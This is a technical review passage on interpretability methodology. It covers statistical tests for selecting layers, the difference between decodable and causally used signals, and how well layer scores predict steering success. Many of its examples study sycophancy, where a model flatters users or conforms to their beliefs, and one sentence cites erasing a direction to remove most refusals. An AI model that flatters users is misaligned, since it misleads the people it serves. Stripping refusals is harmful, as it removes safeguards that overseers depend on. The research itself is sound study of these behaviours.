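Taking the maximum in step 3 accounts for the choice among layers. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for the layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B that best separates true from false sentences, using 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The best layer had a held-out AUROC of 0.938. Vicidomini then randomly swapped the labels within pairs and reran the scan 200 times. The highest AUROC in each run averaged 0.588, above the chance level of 0.5, and was below 0.664 in 95% of runs. No run reached 0.938, so the *p*-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. Unlike Vicidomini's method,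 a mean difference or canonical correlation uses the truth labels to find the direction, so the researcher must recompute it after every shuffle.

Shuffling every layer the same way preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. If each layer were shuffled separately, 32 similar layers would count as 32 independent chances of a high score, and the threshold for the maximum would be too strict.

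*Metacognitive Steering* used a shuffle test to check whether the four layers in its joint decomposition (layers 36, 38, 42 and 48 of Kimi 2.6) vary together. It built the null distribution by shuffling the contrast pairs independently within each layer 1,000 times. The three leading singular values exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled ones, by factors of about 1.55, 1.3 and 1.25 relative to the null. This is evidence that the same pairs vary together across the four layers. But the residual stream carries most of its content forward from layer to layer, so almost any set of pairs should pass this test. The test also uses no behaviour labels, so it cannot identify which layer best encodes a behaviour.

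Several details can invalidate a permutation test for a layer search:

- **Scale.** With raw singular values, the highest shuffled score will nearly always come from the layer with the largest variance, and a real signal in a quieter layer may never exceed it. The researcher can subtract each layer's average shuffled score and divide by the standard deviation of its shuffled scores before taking the maximum.
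- **Grouping.** Shuffles should respect the design of the dataset. For contrast pairs, that means swapping labels within pairs, and for replies with many recorded tokens, it means moving the label of the whole reply.
- **Adjusted data.** Researchers sometimes use regression to remove the effect of a variable such as length before computing CCA. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*, show that simple shuffling then gives too many false positives, because the adjustment makes the examples depend on one another. Even without an adjustment, simple shuffling is unreliable for canonical correlations after the first.
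- **Fixed estimates.** The test must refit everything that the researcher estimated from the labels.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) develops a test of whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training, and measures the effect of not refitting the probe. In simulations with no true effect and a nominal error rate of 5%, resampling the examples while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false positives in up to 9% of cases. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe gave them in about 2%. The test also subtracts an estimated baseline, and the *p*-value of one result on a real model rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when the calculation allowed for the uncertainty in that baseline.

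Refitting can be fast. With ridge regression and a fixed ridge constant, the held-out predictions can be found by computing a matrix once per layer and multiplying it by the list of labels. Each shuffle then needs only one multiplication per layer. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 24 layers and 2,000 examples would take seconds on a laptop.

A low *p*-value means that some layer's activations vary with the labels. The cause could still be a confound such as format or topic, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with confounds too. The signal also may not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probing and several other methods can give plausible findings even on randomly initialised networks. An untrained network's activations still carry information about the input words, which may be enough to predict the label. Running the same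 search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the profile arises without training.

### Which layer wins

Once the researcher has established that there is a signal, its location is still uncertain. Neighbouring layers share most of their noise as well as their signal, so several high scores in a row are not independent confirmation of a peak.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested a rule for finding where a signal starts, using synthetic data with 65 stages and a weak signal that began at stage 20. The rule chose the first of three consecutive stages whose scores exceeded a threshold set using shuffled labels. When the noise in adjacent stages had a correlation of 0.9, this rule placed the start at stage 1. Requiring five consecutive stages correctly placed it at stage 20. They then applied both rules to shuffled labels in a model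 that predicts protein structures. The three-stage rule falsely found a signal in 12% to 17% of the shuffled profiles, and the five-stage rule in 4% to 7%, close to the intended 5%.

A bootstrap shows how much the top-scoring layer depends on the particular examples sampled. The researcher draws 400 examples with replacement from the original 400, which gives about 253 distinct ones, and fits every layer on them. The 147 or so examples left out serve as the test set, so no example is used for both fitting and testing. The researcher records which layer scores highest and repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. If layer 14 scores highest in 40% of the draws and layers 13 and 15 in most of the rest, the data support a peak around layer 14 but not at layer 14 in particular. Every layer is fitted and tested on the same examples in each draw, so this comparison is more sensitive than checking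 whether the layers' separate error bars overlap.

The spread of the bootstrap results matters even when the estimate looks good. In simulations by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, the bootstrap interval for the weak signal covered 22 of the 65 stages even when the five-stage rule had found the correct stage. They recommend treating such a wide interval as unresolved.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* reports probe accuracies that are too similar across layers to single one out. Its three-way probes covered 11 layers from layer 5 to layer 29. Their five-fold accuracy was highest at layers 13 and 15 (0.973) and lowest at layer 25 (0.945), a gap of 0.028. The standard deviation between folds ranged from 0.014 to 0.041, so a typical layer's average has a standard error of about 0.013. If all 11 layers had the same true accuracy, the average gap between the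 best and worst would be about 0.041 with independent errors, or about 0.029 with a correlation of 0.5 between the layers' errors. The observed gap is therefore no larger than expected if no layer were better than any other.

The examples may have been too easy. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* made replies more sycophantic by having the model rewrite them three times. A language-model judge gave the final versions the maximum of 4 for overt flattery but only 0.96 for conforming to the user's beliefs. Lavish praise is easy to recognise from the words alone, which could explain why layer 5 did about as well as the middle layers. Subtler examples, or a canonical correlation instead of accuracy, might show a peak.

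The study steered at layer 19 because it was the only layer with a publicly available sparse autoencoder. Accuracy at that layer was 0.952, and the profile across layers was so flat that convenience was as good a reason as the scores for choosing a layer. When the bootstrap or the profile leaves several layers tied, the researcher should include all of them in the causal tests.

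## Testing whether the network uses what a layer encodes

Once a high score has passed these checks, the researcher can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. This tests whether the network uses the signal.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

The residual stream can carry a signal well past the last layer that uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a 12-layer vision model trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe on an image patch containing an object predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count no longer changed the model's answer. The model answers from a separate summary token, which apparently no longer took in information from the patches by then. A layer search on the patches would have picked these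 final layers.

A probe may also rely on a confound, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimates how much a confound can contribute to a probe's accuracy. It studies when Llama 3.3 70B asks a clarifying question instead of answering a request that involves a conflict of values. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted this with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) of up to 0.87. But a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had written none of the replies, reached 0.72. Ambiguous prompts tend to lead to clarifying questions, and both models probably represent the ambiguity.

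Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the network may use only some of the information the probe reads from it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 200 features most aligned with the probe, only 22 were among the 200 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half.

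Finally, a network may hold several copies of a signal, so a test that removes only one can make the signal look unused even though the network uses it. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), switching off a single sparse-autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it, perhaps because other features carried the same signal.

### Erasing the signal

The first test removes the top singular directions at a layer and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the columns of *U*ᵣ are the left singular vectors to remove, the edited activation is

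*x*′ = *x* − *U*ᵣ*U*ᵣᵀ(*x* − *x̄*)

To test whether the network uses what a layer encodes, a researcher can remove the encoding direction from the layer's activations and then measure the behaviour. With a 0/1 label, the removal gives every activation the same position along the difference between the two class means. Tiwari and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind, called amnesic probing, found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much a task depends on the property.

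Removing every direction with a nonzero singular value makes the cross-covariance zero. LEACE achieves this with a smaller edit. For a 0/1 label, both methods move each activation along the mean difference, but the distance LEACE moves it depends only on its position along Fisher's discriminant. For example, if a point in the red and blue picture is 10 units to the right of the overall average and at the same height, the plain projection above moves it by 8.9 units and LEACE moves it by 0.11. Most of the larger move has nothing to do with sycophancy, and any change in behaviour might come from that extra movement.

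Testing directions on the same examples used to fit them can mislead here too. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), removing 3 of 4,096 directions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the examples used to find those directions, but made no significant difference on new examples. Fitting a new probe to the edited activations can show whether the signal is gone.

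### Injecting the signal into neutral runs

The second test adds the mean difference, or a combination of the top singular directions, to activations from inputs that do not elicit the behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding directions as a test of whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing them as evidence of whether they are necessary.

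A successful injection does not show that the network normally produces the behaviour this way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), using vectors averaged from prompts that demonstrated a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and the other made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations with and without a correct demonstration. At that size, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later one. Scaled down to the length of that typical difference, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%. Injection tests should therefore include a vector no longer than the difference that occurs between real examples.

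A failed injection is also hard to interpret. In *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a probe could read a label from Pythia language models with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing along random directions in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. The pushes were small and at a single layer, so larger pushes or pushes at more layers might have worked.

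### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Swapping, usually called activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a matched run. The network itself produced the inserted activation, so its size is natural. For sycophancy, the two prompts could differ only in whether the professor places Bishkek in Germany or in Kyrgyzstan. If the researcher copies an activation from the Germany run into the Kyrgyzstan run and the reply changes, something in that activation affects the reply.

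A full swap transfers everything that differs between the inputs. To test only the directions found by the layer search, the researcher can replace just the part of the target activation *x*ₜ that lies along them with the same part of the source activation *x*ₛ:

*x*′ = *x*ₜ + *U*ᵣ*U*ᵣᵀ(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ)

Shih and colleagues ran a similar test using class averages. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which the model writes down the current state after each move. At layer 12, they shifted the activation at one written state towards the average for a different state, within a 16-dimensional subspace built from differences between class averages. The written text stayed the same, but the model worked out the next step from the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. Edits in random subspaces of the same dimension had this effect in about 2% of cases.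 When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which is stronger evidence of use than a changed answer alone because it shows that later layers were computing with the edited value.

Swaps can also reveal signals that a layer search would miss. In Huang and Chang's counting model, copying an object's middle-layer activation from a two-object image to the same object in a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. But probes could recover little about the count from these activations.

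Swapping activations at a single layer can miss a signal that the network uses. In Shih and colleagues' language tasks, swapping in the correct activation at the chosen layer alone had almost no effect, but doing so at that layer and all later ones produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in each model.

### Controls of equal dimension and size

Each of these tests needs a comparison edit. For erasure, the usual control removes the same number of random directions, but this often doesn't match the size of the edit. Six random directions in a 200-dimensional layer contain 3% of the variance on average, while the top six singular directions may contain far more because they tend to align with high-variance directions.

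Shuffling the labels and repeating the decomposition gives control directions that match the real ones more closely, because directions found from sampling noise also tend to have high variance. The researcher should still compare how far the real and control edits move the activations. In a swap, the researcher can build the control by copying the activations' components along the same number of random directions and scaling the resulting change to the same length as the real one.

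Injection tests should use control vectors of the same length as the intended vector, including directions taken from other tasks. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen test, a random vector produced only 17.5% of the reference effect, but three other structured vectors produced 61% to 67%, more than the intended vector. With only the random control, the intended vector would have looked specific to its task.

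The output also has to remain usable. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a flipped answer only if the model still replied with True or False, which it did throughout their feature-removal tests.

### Erasing clinical measures from EEG models

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies the erasure test to the unwhitened cross-covariance. EEG records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. The study covers three models trained on EEG recordings, five clinical tasks such as sleep staging, and 63 measures that specialists calculate by hand, such as the power in a frequency band. For each of the 945 combinations of model, task and measure, the researchers found which of 12 layers best predicted the measure. They then removed the left singular vectors of the cross-covariance at that layer and recorded how far the model's score on the clinical task fell.

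A measure counted as used if the fall was reliably above zero on held-out recordings, after correction for multiple tests, and larger than the fall from removing a random subspace. Of the 945 combinations, 847 passed the encoding test, and 648 of those passed the test of use. The other 199, or 23% of the encoded combinations, did not.

The figure of 648 may be too high. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the measure had columns, usually six out of 200, so it probably removed less variance than the real edit. The real fall also only had to be larger than the random one, by any amount. The researchers ran the closer control, with shuffled labels, but did not use it to decide which measures passed.

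Some of the largest effects look like general damage to the model. The largest fall in score was 0.529, on a task where the intact model scored 0.700, and erasing any one of six measures produced it. The tie suggests that each erasure left the model giving nearly the same answer to every recording. Many frequency measures are also strongly correlated with each other, so erasing one partly erases others, and the test cannot show which of them the model relies on.

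### Transplanting a maze agent's memory

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened on directions found by canonical correlation. They trained a recurrent network to navigate 10 × 10 mazes while seeing only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. The network's memory is a single hidden vector of 128 numbers, which it updates at every step. They turned each path into a 21 × 21 greyscale image and used canonical correlation to compare the hidden vectors with the images. Each of the first ten canonical correlations was above 0.8.

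They then measured how long the agent took to settle on a successful route:

| Intervention on the hidden vector | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Replace it with one from the best route | 50 |
| Same replacement, but randomise all except the most correlated dimensions | 50 |
| Same replacement, but randomise the most correlated dimensions | 250 |

Jin and Jia typically selected the top five to ten dimensions, so in the third row they randomised more than 100 others. The result in that row is good evidence that the selected dimensions are sufficient to transfer the advantage of knowing the route. The evidence that the agent needs them is weaker, because in the last row it lost the benefit of the transplant but did no worse than usual. Jin and Jia also write that disrupting these dimensions doubles path length and halves success, but their detailed results give only the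 times in the table.

The recurrent design makes the result easier to interpret because all of the agent's memory has to pass through one vector. In a transformer, later layers can also retrieve information from earlier tokens.

### Injecting and removing modes of sycophancy

Jain and colleagues ran both injection and removal on the transformer Gemma-2-9B-it. They used system prompts to give the model a neutral persona or one of three sycophantic ones, which agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. To isolate the shift due to each sycophantic persona, they subtracted the neutral activation for the same situation. They then used principal component analysis to find directions from the variance of these shifts, rather than from a cross-covariance with labels.

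The injection test took each mode's average shift, kept only the part along eight directions, and added it to neutral runs at layer 18. This recovered 0.98 of the full behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 0.86 for warmth and 0.40 for conflict avoidance. The standard deviations were 0.34, 2.30 and 2.32, so only the approval-seeking result was reasonably consistent. The test also had no random directions for comparison.

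The removal test erased 32 directions at layer 22, at the last token only, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. After subtracting the effect of erasing random directions, the disruption was under 7% of that caused by setting the whole layer to zero, which is a drastic change. This percentage does not measure how much sycophancy fell, because the test did not grade how sycophantic the replies were.

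Jain and colleagues attribute the small effect to redundancy within the representation, but their probe results suggest that much of the redundancy lies outside it. After they removed ten directions at the last token, a probe assigned an average of 34% of sycophantic examples to the correct mode at layer 18 and 37% at layer 22, little better than guessing among three modes. So little linear information about the mode remained at that token. But the persona instructions were still in the context, and later layers could get the information from them again.

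Erasing the directions had the most effect several layers after layer 18, where the modes were furthest apart. At layer 18 itself, erasing them did almost nothing. The effect for warmth was about 80 times as large at layer 22, and the effect for conflict avoidance peaked at layer 26.

### What a null result after erasure proves

Injection and removal can give opposite results because injection tests whether a signal is sufficient for a behaviour, while removal tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two token positions hold copies of a sycophancy signal, and either copy is enough to produce a sycophantic reply. Injecting the signal at one position in a neutral run will produce sycophancy, but removing it from that position in a sycophantic run will change nothing. If the reply instead requires two different signals, removing either one will stop the behaviour, but injecting only one will have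 no effect.

Jain and colleagues' results fit the first case, but they would also fit if the injection worked through a route the model does not normally use, as in Shih and colleagues' language tasks.

If erasing the linear signal at a layer and a set of tokens causes no detectable change in the behaviour, the network can produce the behaviour without the linear signal at that layer and those tokens. This conclusion requires that a new probe fails on held-out edited activations and that the test had enough examples to detect a meaningful change. The network may still use the signal when it is present. After erasure, later layers may rebuild the signal from other tokens, or the network may use nonlinear information that the erasure left behind.

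Erasing the signal at every layer and token blocks more of these routes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing a single direction from every layer eliminated most refusals. The direction may need to change from layer to layer, because *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that the shift caused by an injected vector drifts through later layers, although it stays close to a common direction.

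*From Behavior to Mechanism* combines this broader erasure with an injection test. The researchers computed the mean difference for clarifying questions at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B, using half of the 100 prompts, and tested it on the other half. Adding the vector raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. These were large changes to the activations, since the largest vectors used were about as long as a typical activation at that layer.

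Projecting the same direction out of all 80 layers reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in 50 replies. When the researchers swapped the two halves of the data and repeated the test, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 questions in the first test and 23 in the second, even though it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies. The direction was therefore necessary for most of the clarifying questions.

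## Whether high-scoring layers are good layers to steer

Erasure and injection tests can show that a network uses a signal at a layer. A researcher who wants to change the behaviour also needs to know whether steering works better at that layer than at others, and whether the layer's score could have predicted this. Several studies have compared layer scores with steering results. Most used a score closely related to the canonical correlation for a two-class label, and none used the canonical correlations for a label with several classes.

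### Tracing and editing facts

Researchers faced a similar problem when they began to edit facts in language models. ROME, a method that replaces a stored fact by changing one MLP weight matrix, edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. Its developers chose this layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Unlike a singular value, this recovery measures an effect on the output, so it should be a better guide to where to intervene.

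*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and compared each fact's tracing effect at a layer with ROME's success in replacing it with a false one there. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

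ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with a blurred subject and the true answer as the target. In this task, tracing effects were related to success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. The study shows that a network can be easy to change at a layer that appears to hold little of the relevant information. Changing weights differs from adding a vector to activations, though, so the same may not be true of steering.

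### Separation scores that predicted steering

The best evidence in favour of layer scores comes from Hundia and colleagues, who scored layers with *d*′. For a given dataset, *d*′ ranks the layers in the same order as the correlation between the label and position along the mean difference. For each of five behaviours in three models, they built steering vectors from 300 multiple-choice questions, chose the steering strength using 50 more, and measured on another 50 how often the steered model gave the answer that fits the behaviour.

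Steering at the layer with the highest *d*′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest *d*′ and keeping the best achieved 97%. The first method took 5 steered runs and the second took 15, instead of 110.

The top-scoring layer steered poorly in some cases, which the medians don't show. For sycophancy, steering at the top-scoring layer raised the rate of matching answers from 0.54 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where the best layer reached 0.78. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it lowered the rate from 0.86 to 0.82, but even the best layer reached only 0.88. That gain of 0.02 is just one of the 50 test questions, so percentages of it mean little. Hallucination in Llama was a clearer failure, with the top-scoring layer gaining 0.12 out of a possible 0.44.

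A high *d*′ did not make the choice of steering layer more reliable. The highest values were roughly 5 to 10 for hallucination and 1.7 to 2.5 for sycophancy and survival instinct, yet the top-scoring layer for survival instinct matched the best layer to steer in two of the three models.

The 83% figure is also hard to judge, because the main comparison includes neither a random layer nor a fixed middle layer. The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, since earlier work had found the others less steerable. If most layers in that range steer well, choosing one at random might also achieve much of the possible gain.

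In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the squared distance between the two class means divided by the sum of the two classes' total variances. When the classes are balanced, this ratio ranks layers in the same order as the raw singular value divided by the square root of the layer's total variance. They defined steerability as how fast the model's preference for the answer that matches the behaviour rises with steering strength.

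Across all combinations of dataset and layer, the correlation between the ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model. Some of this correlation comes from differences between datasets, which don't help in choosing a layer. With each dataset's average removed, leaving only differences between layers, the correlations were still between 0.69 and 0.78. The rank correlations were lower, from 0.43 to 0.70, and these matter more for choosing a layer because the choice depends on how the layers rank.

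The size of the steering vector may explain part of the relation. A steering strength of 1 adds the whole mean difference, which is large relative to a layer's normal variation when the layer has a high signal-to-noise ratio. The same strength therefore disturbs high-scoring layers more. This problem affects Hundia and colleagues' results less because they chose the best of five strengths separately for each layer.

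Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the true direction. Separation plausibly predicts steering because the mean difference is a better estimate of the direction where the classes are well separated. But a well-estimated direction may still have little effect on later layers.

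### Different peaks for reading and steering

Wang and colleagues found that, in three models that accept text, audio and images, the best layers for reading emotions were far from the best layers for steering them. They scored layers by the accuracy of linear probes on whitened activations, which is closer to canonical correlation than *d*′ is. They steered by adding a vector for an emotion, and a separate classifier judged the emotion of the generated text. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

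| Model | Best-reading layer (depth) | Best-steering layer (depth) | Correlation between the two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count the profiles as dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was at least 0.30. Layers that were better for reading therefore also tended to be somewhat better for steering, even though the top-scoring layer was a poor choice.

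The reported difference in effect, roughly 26-fold, compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Adding a joy vector at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of Qwen2.5-Omni raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.549, while adding the vector only at layer 27, the best-reading layer, raised the probability by 0.021. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27. The layer 18 estimate came from 30 prompts and its confidence interval just included zero, but a larger sweep gave a similar effect of 0.194.

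For the Qwen2.5-Omni reading score, Wang and colleagues trained probes on audio or image activations and tested them on text activations. Layer 27 is therefore where the emotion signal carries over best from audio or images to text, which may not be where emotion in text is easiest to read.

MiniCPM-o has the most surprising profile, because reading works best at an early layer, but it also has the weakest steering results. Adding the joy vector at four layers raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with a confidence interval from −0.064 to 0.122. With an effect this small, it is hard to tell which layer is best to steer.

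The other negative result comes from speech recognition. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce errors for groups of speakers whom three speech models transcribed badly. They trained probes for speakers' sex, age and accent at every layer, then moved the activations of one group towards those of a group with fewer errors, for example from teenagers towards people in their forties.

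The relation between probe accuracy and the reduction in errors varied widely. For sex in the model Whisper, the rank correlation across layers was 0.004, with the best probe at layer 9 and the best steering at layer 23. The correlation was −0.29 when steering used the probe's own direction instead of the mean difference. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with the best probe at layer 13 and the best steering at layer 12. On a second collection of recordings, it was 0.51.

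However, steering hardly worked at any layer. In 22 follow-up tests of the more promising settings and some controls, no group's word error rate fell by as much as 0.7 percentage points, and only nine confidence intervals lay entirely below zero. When effects are this small, noise largely determines how the layers rank, which pushes the correlation towards zero. The labels also described the speaker rather than the behaviour that steering was meant to change. A low correlation here is evidence against using a speaker's sex to fix transcription errors, but much weaker evidence about steering sycophancy with sycophancy labels.

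### Discriminability and random choice

Nguyen and colleagues compared ways of choosing a layer to steer, including a random baseline, which Hundia and colleagues' main comparison lacks. They used six persona tasks, such as conscientiousness, in which the model answers Yes or No. Their discriminability score ranks layers in the same order as *d*′ when both are computed from the same activations. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that fits the persona when they steered at one layer.

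| Model | No steering | Random layer | Discriminability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

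Choosing the most discriminable layer beat choosing a layer at random in only two of the five models. In one of those two, Qwen-7B, no method improved on the unsteered model by more than 0.7 points. In Qwen-3B, steering at the most discriminable layer was worse than not steering. Averaged over the five models, choosing by discriminability scored 76.5% and choosing at random scored 76.6%.

LayerNavigator adds a consistency term to discriminability. The term is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and each contrast pair's difference in activations, so it is 1 if all the differences point the same way, whatever their lengths. Adding it improved on discriminability alone in four of the five models. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's six models, the same average predicted steerability about as well as the signal-to-noise ratio did, and the two measures were generally correlated. LayerNavigator's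 two terms may therefore overlap a good deal.

TopoSteer, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, scores a layer by how spread out the differences within pairs are. It treats each difference as a point, joins all the points with the shortest set of straight lines, and adds up the lengths. Suppose three pairs have differences of 4, 5 and 6 along one axis at one layer, and of 1, 5 and 9 at another. The steering vector is 5 at both layers, but the total length is 2 at the first and 8 at the second, so TopoSteer ranks the second layer higher.

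Nguyen and colleagues prove that TopoSteer and discriminability rank layers in opposite orders when the layers differ only in variation within each class. More variation lengthens the lines and makes the classes harder to separate. A larger gap between the classes can also lower the TopoSteer score, because the method first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which grows with the gap.

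It is not obvious why a wide spread in the differences within pairs should make a layer better to steer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these differences matter because the steering vector is their average. But when the differences vary widely, their average describes any single pair less well, which seems like a reason to avoid the layer.

The directions-only version of TopoSteer strengthens this doubt. It scales each difference to length 1 before measuring the spread, so its score is high when the directions disagree, whereas LayerNavigator's consistency term is high when they agree. When Nguyen and colleagues steered at one, two or three layers, this version beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers. The standard version of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 7, lost in 7 and tied in 1. Two methods that favour nearly opposite properties can both outperform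 random choice if each happens to select layers at a useful depth for some other reason.

### Reading a layer through the output matrix

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile, a score that uses the logit lens to read each layer through the model's output matrix instead of measuring separation. Its main component is the share of prompts for which the correct next word is ranked first, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". The score needs no trained classifier, but each prompt must have a single correct next word.

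In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of steering varied similarly across layers, and its rank correlation with the score was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five kinds of prompt. Both rise with depth, so some correlation was inevitable, but a correlation of 0.51 remained in the pooled data after Billa controlled for depth.

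When Billa excluded the final layer, where the logit lens is unreliable, steering at the highest-scoring layer achieved at least 99.6% of the best layer's effect for every kind of prompt. When the final layer was included, it scored highest for geography prompts, and steering there achieved only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. Always steering at the second-to-last layer would have achieved between 79% and 100%, so choosing the layer by score was only modestly better than using a fixed rule in this model.

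Billa also tried the tuned lens, a trained correction to the logit lens that detects information at earlier layers. It was a worse guide to steering for four of the five kinds of prompt. Steering at the layer it chose gave 8% of the best effect for analogies and slightly lowered the probability of the target for arithmetic. Billa attributes this to the network decoding a steered activation with its own output matrix, without the correction. The effect of steering therefore depends on whether the added vector points towards the target word in that matrix, not on whether another method could extract the information.

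Billa reports a more direct failure for trained probes. Logistic regression was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the layer where it was most accurate achieved about 1% of the best effect for sequences such as the months of the year, 40% for geography and 87% for arithmetic. The classes were very unequal, however, which may weaken this evidence against label-based scores. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probes had to separate those prompts from the rest, as the steering vectors did, always guessing the larger class would have been right 98% of the time. For geography and arithmetic, it would have been right about 90% and 88% of the time. Accuracy could therefore have been high at every layer, regardless of how strong the signal was there.

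Another of Billa's experiments used a score from the cross-covariance family, the separation of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. Across eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this score had a correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering. Both the score and the effect rose with depth, and the layers ranged from the first to the last, so much of the correlation may arise because steering works poorly in the earliest layers.

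The Linear Accessibility Profile cannot easily replace these scores for a behaviour like sycophancy because, as Hundia and colleagues point out, no single next word represents it.

### Why a readable layer may steer badly

One proposed reason is that too few layers remain after a late layer to act on the change. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the rank of the target emotion's word among possible next words across the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. The word ranked around ten thousandth until layer 23, when it jumped to near the top. Steering worked best a few layers before that jump. They argue that by layer 27 the next word is already determined, so the change comes too late.

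They turned this idea into a formula in which the effect of steering is proportional to

max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, number of layers left − τ)

The formula has two thresholds, θ and τ, which were fitted separately for each model. It correctly predicted the steering peak at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni and was off by one layer in Phi-4, predicting layer 16 instead of 15. In MiniCPM-o, it predicted layer 10, but the peak was at layer 19. Two adjustable thresholds can easily match a single peak, so the two successes only weakly support the idea, and the failure is a real problem for it. Most of MiniCPM-o's layers come after the one where the behaviour can be read best.

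Steering late also works well in some tasks. The best layers in Billa's experiments were 22 to 24 out of 26. For conscientiousness in Qwen-3B, the directions-only version of TopoSteer selected the last three layers and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. Late steering may fail to change the tone of a long reply because too few layers remain, but having few layers left does not always make steering fail.

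Later layers may also undo the change. Bourrel and colleagues saw this in the speech model Wav2Vec2 when they pushed male speakers' activations at layer 4 towards the female class, along a direction taken from a probe. At the next layer, a probe classified 99.9% of the male recordings as female, up from 8.1%. By the final layer the figure was 40.6%, almost the same as the 39.7% without steering, and transcription was slightly worse.

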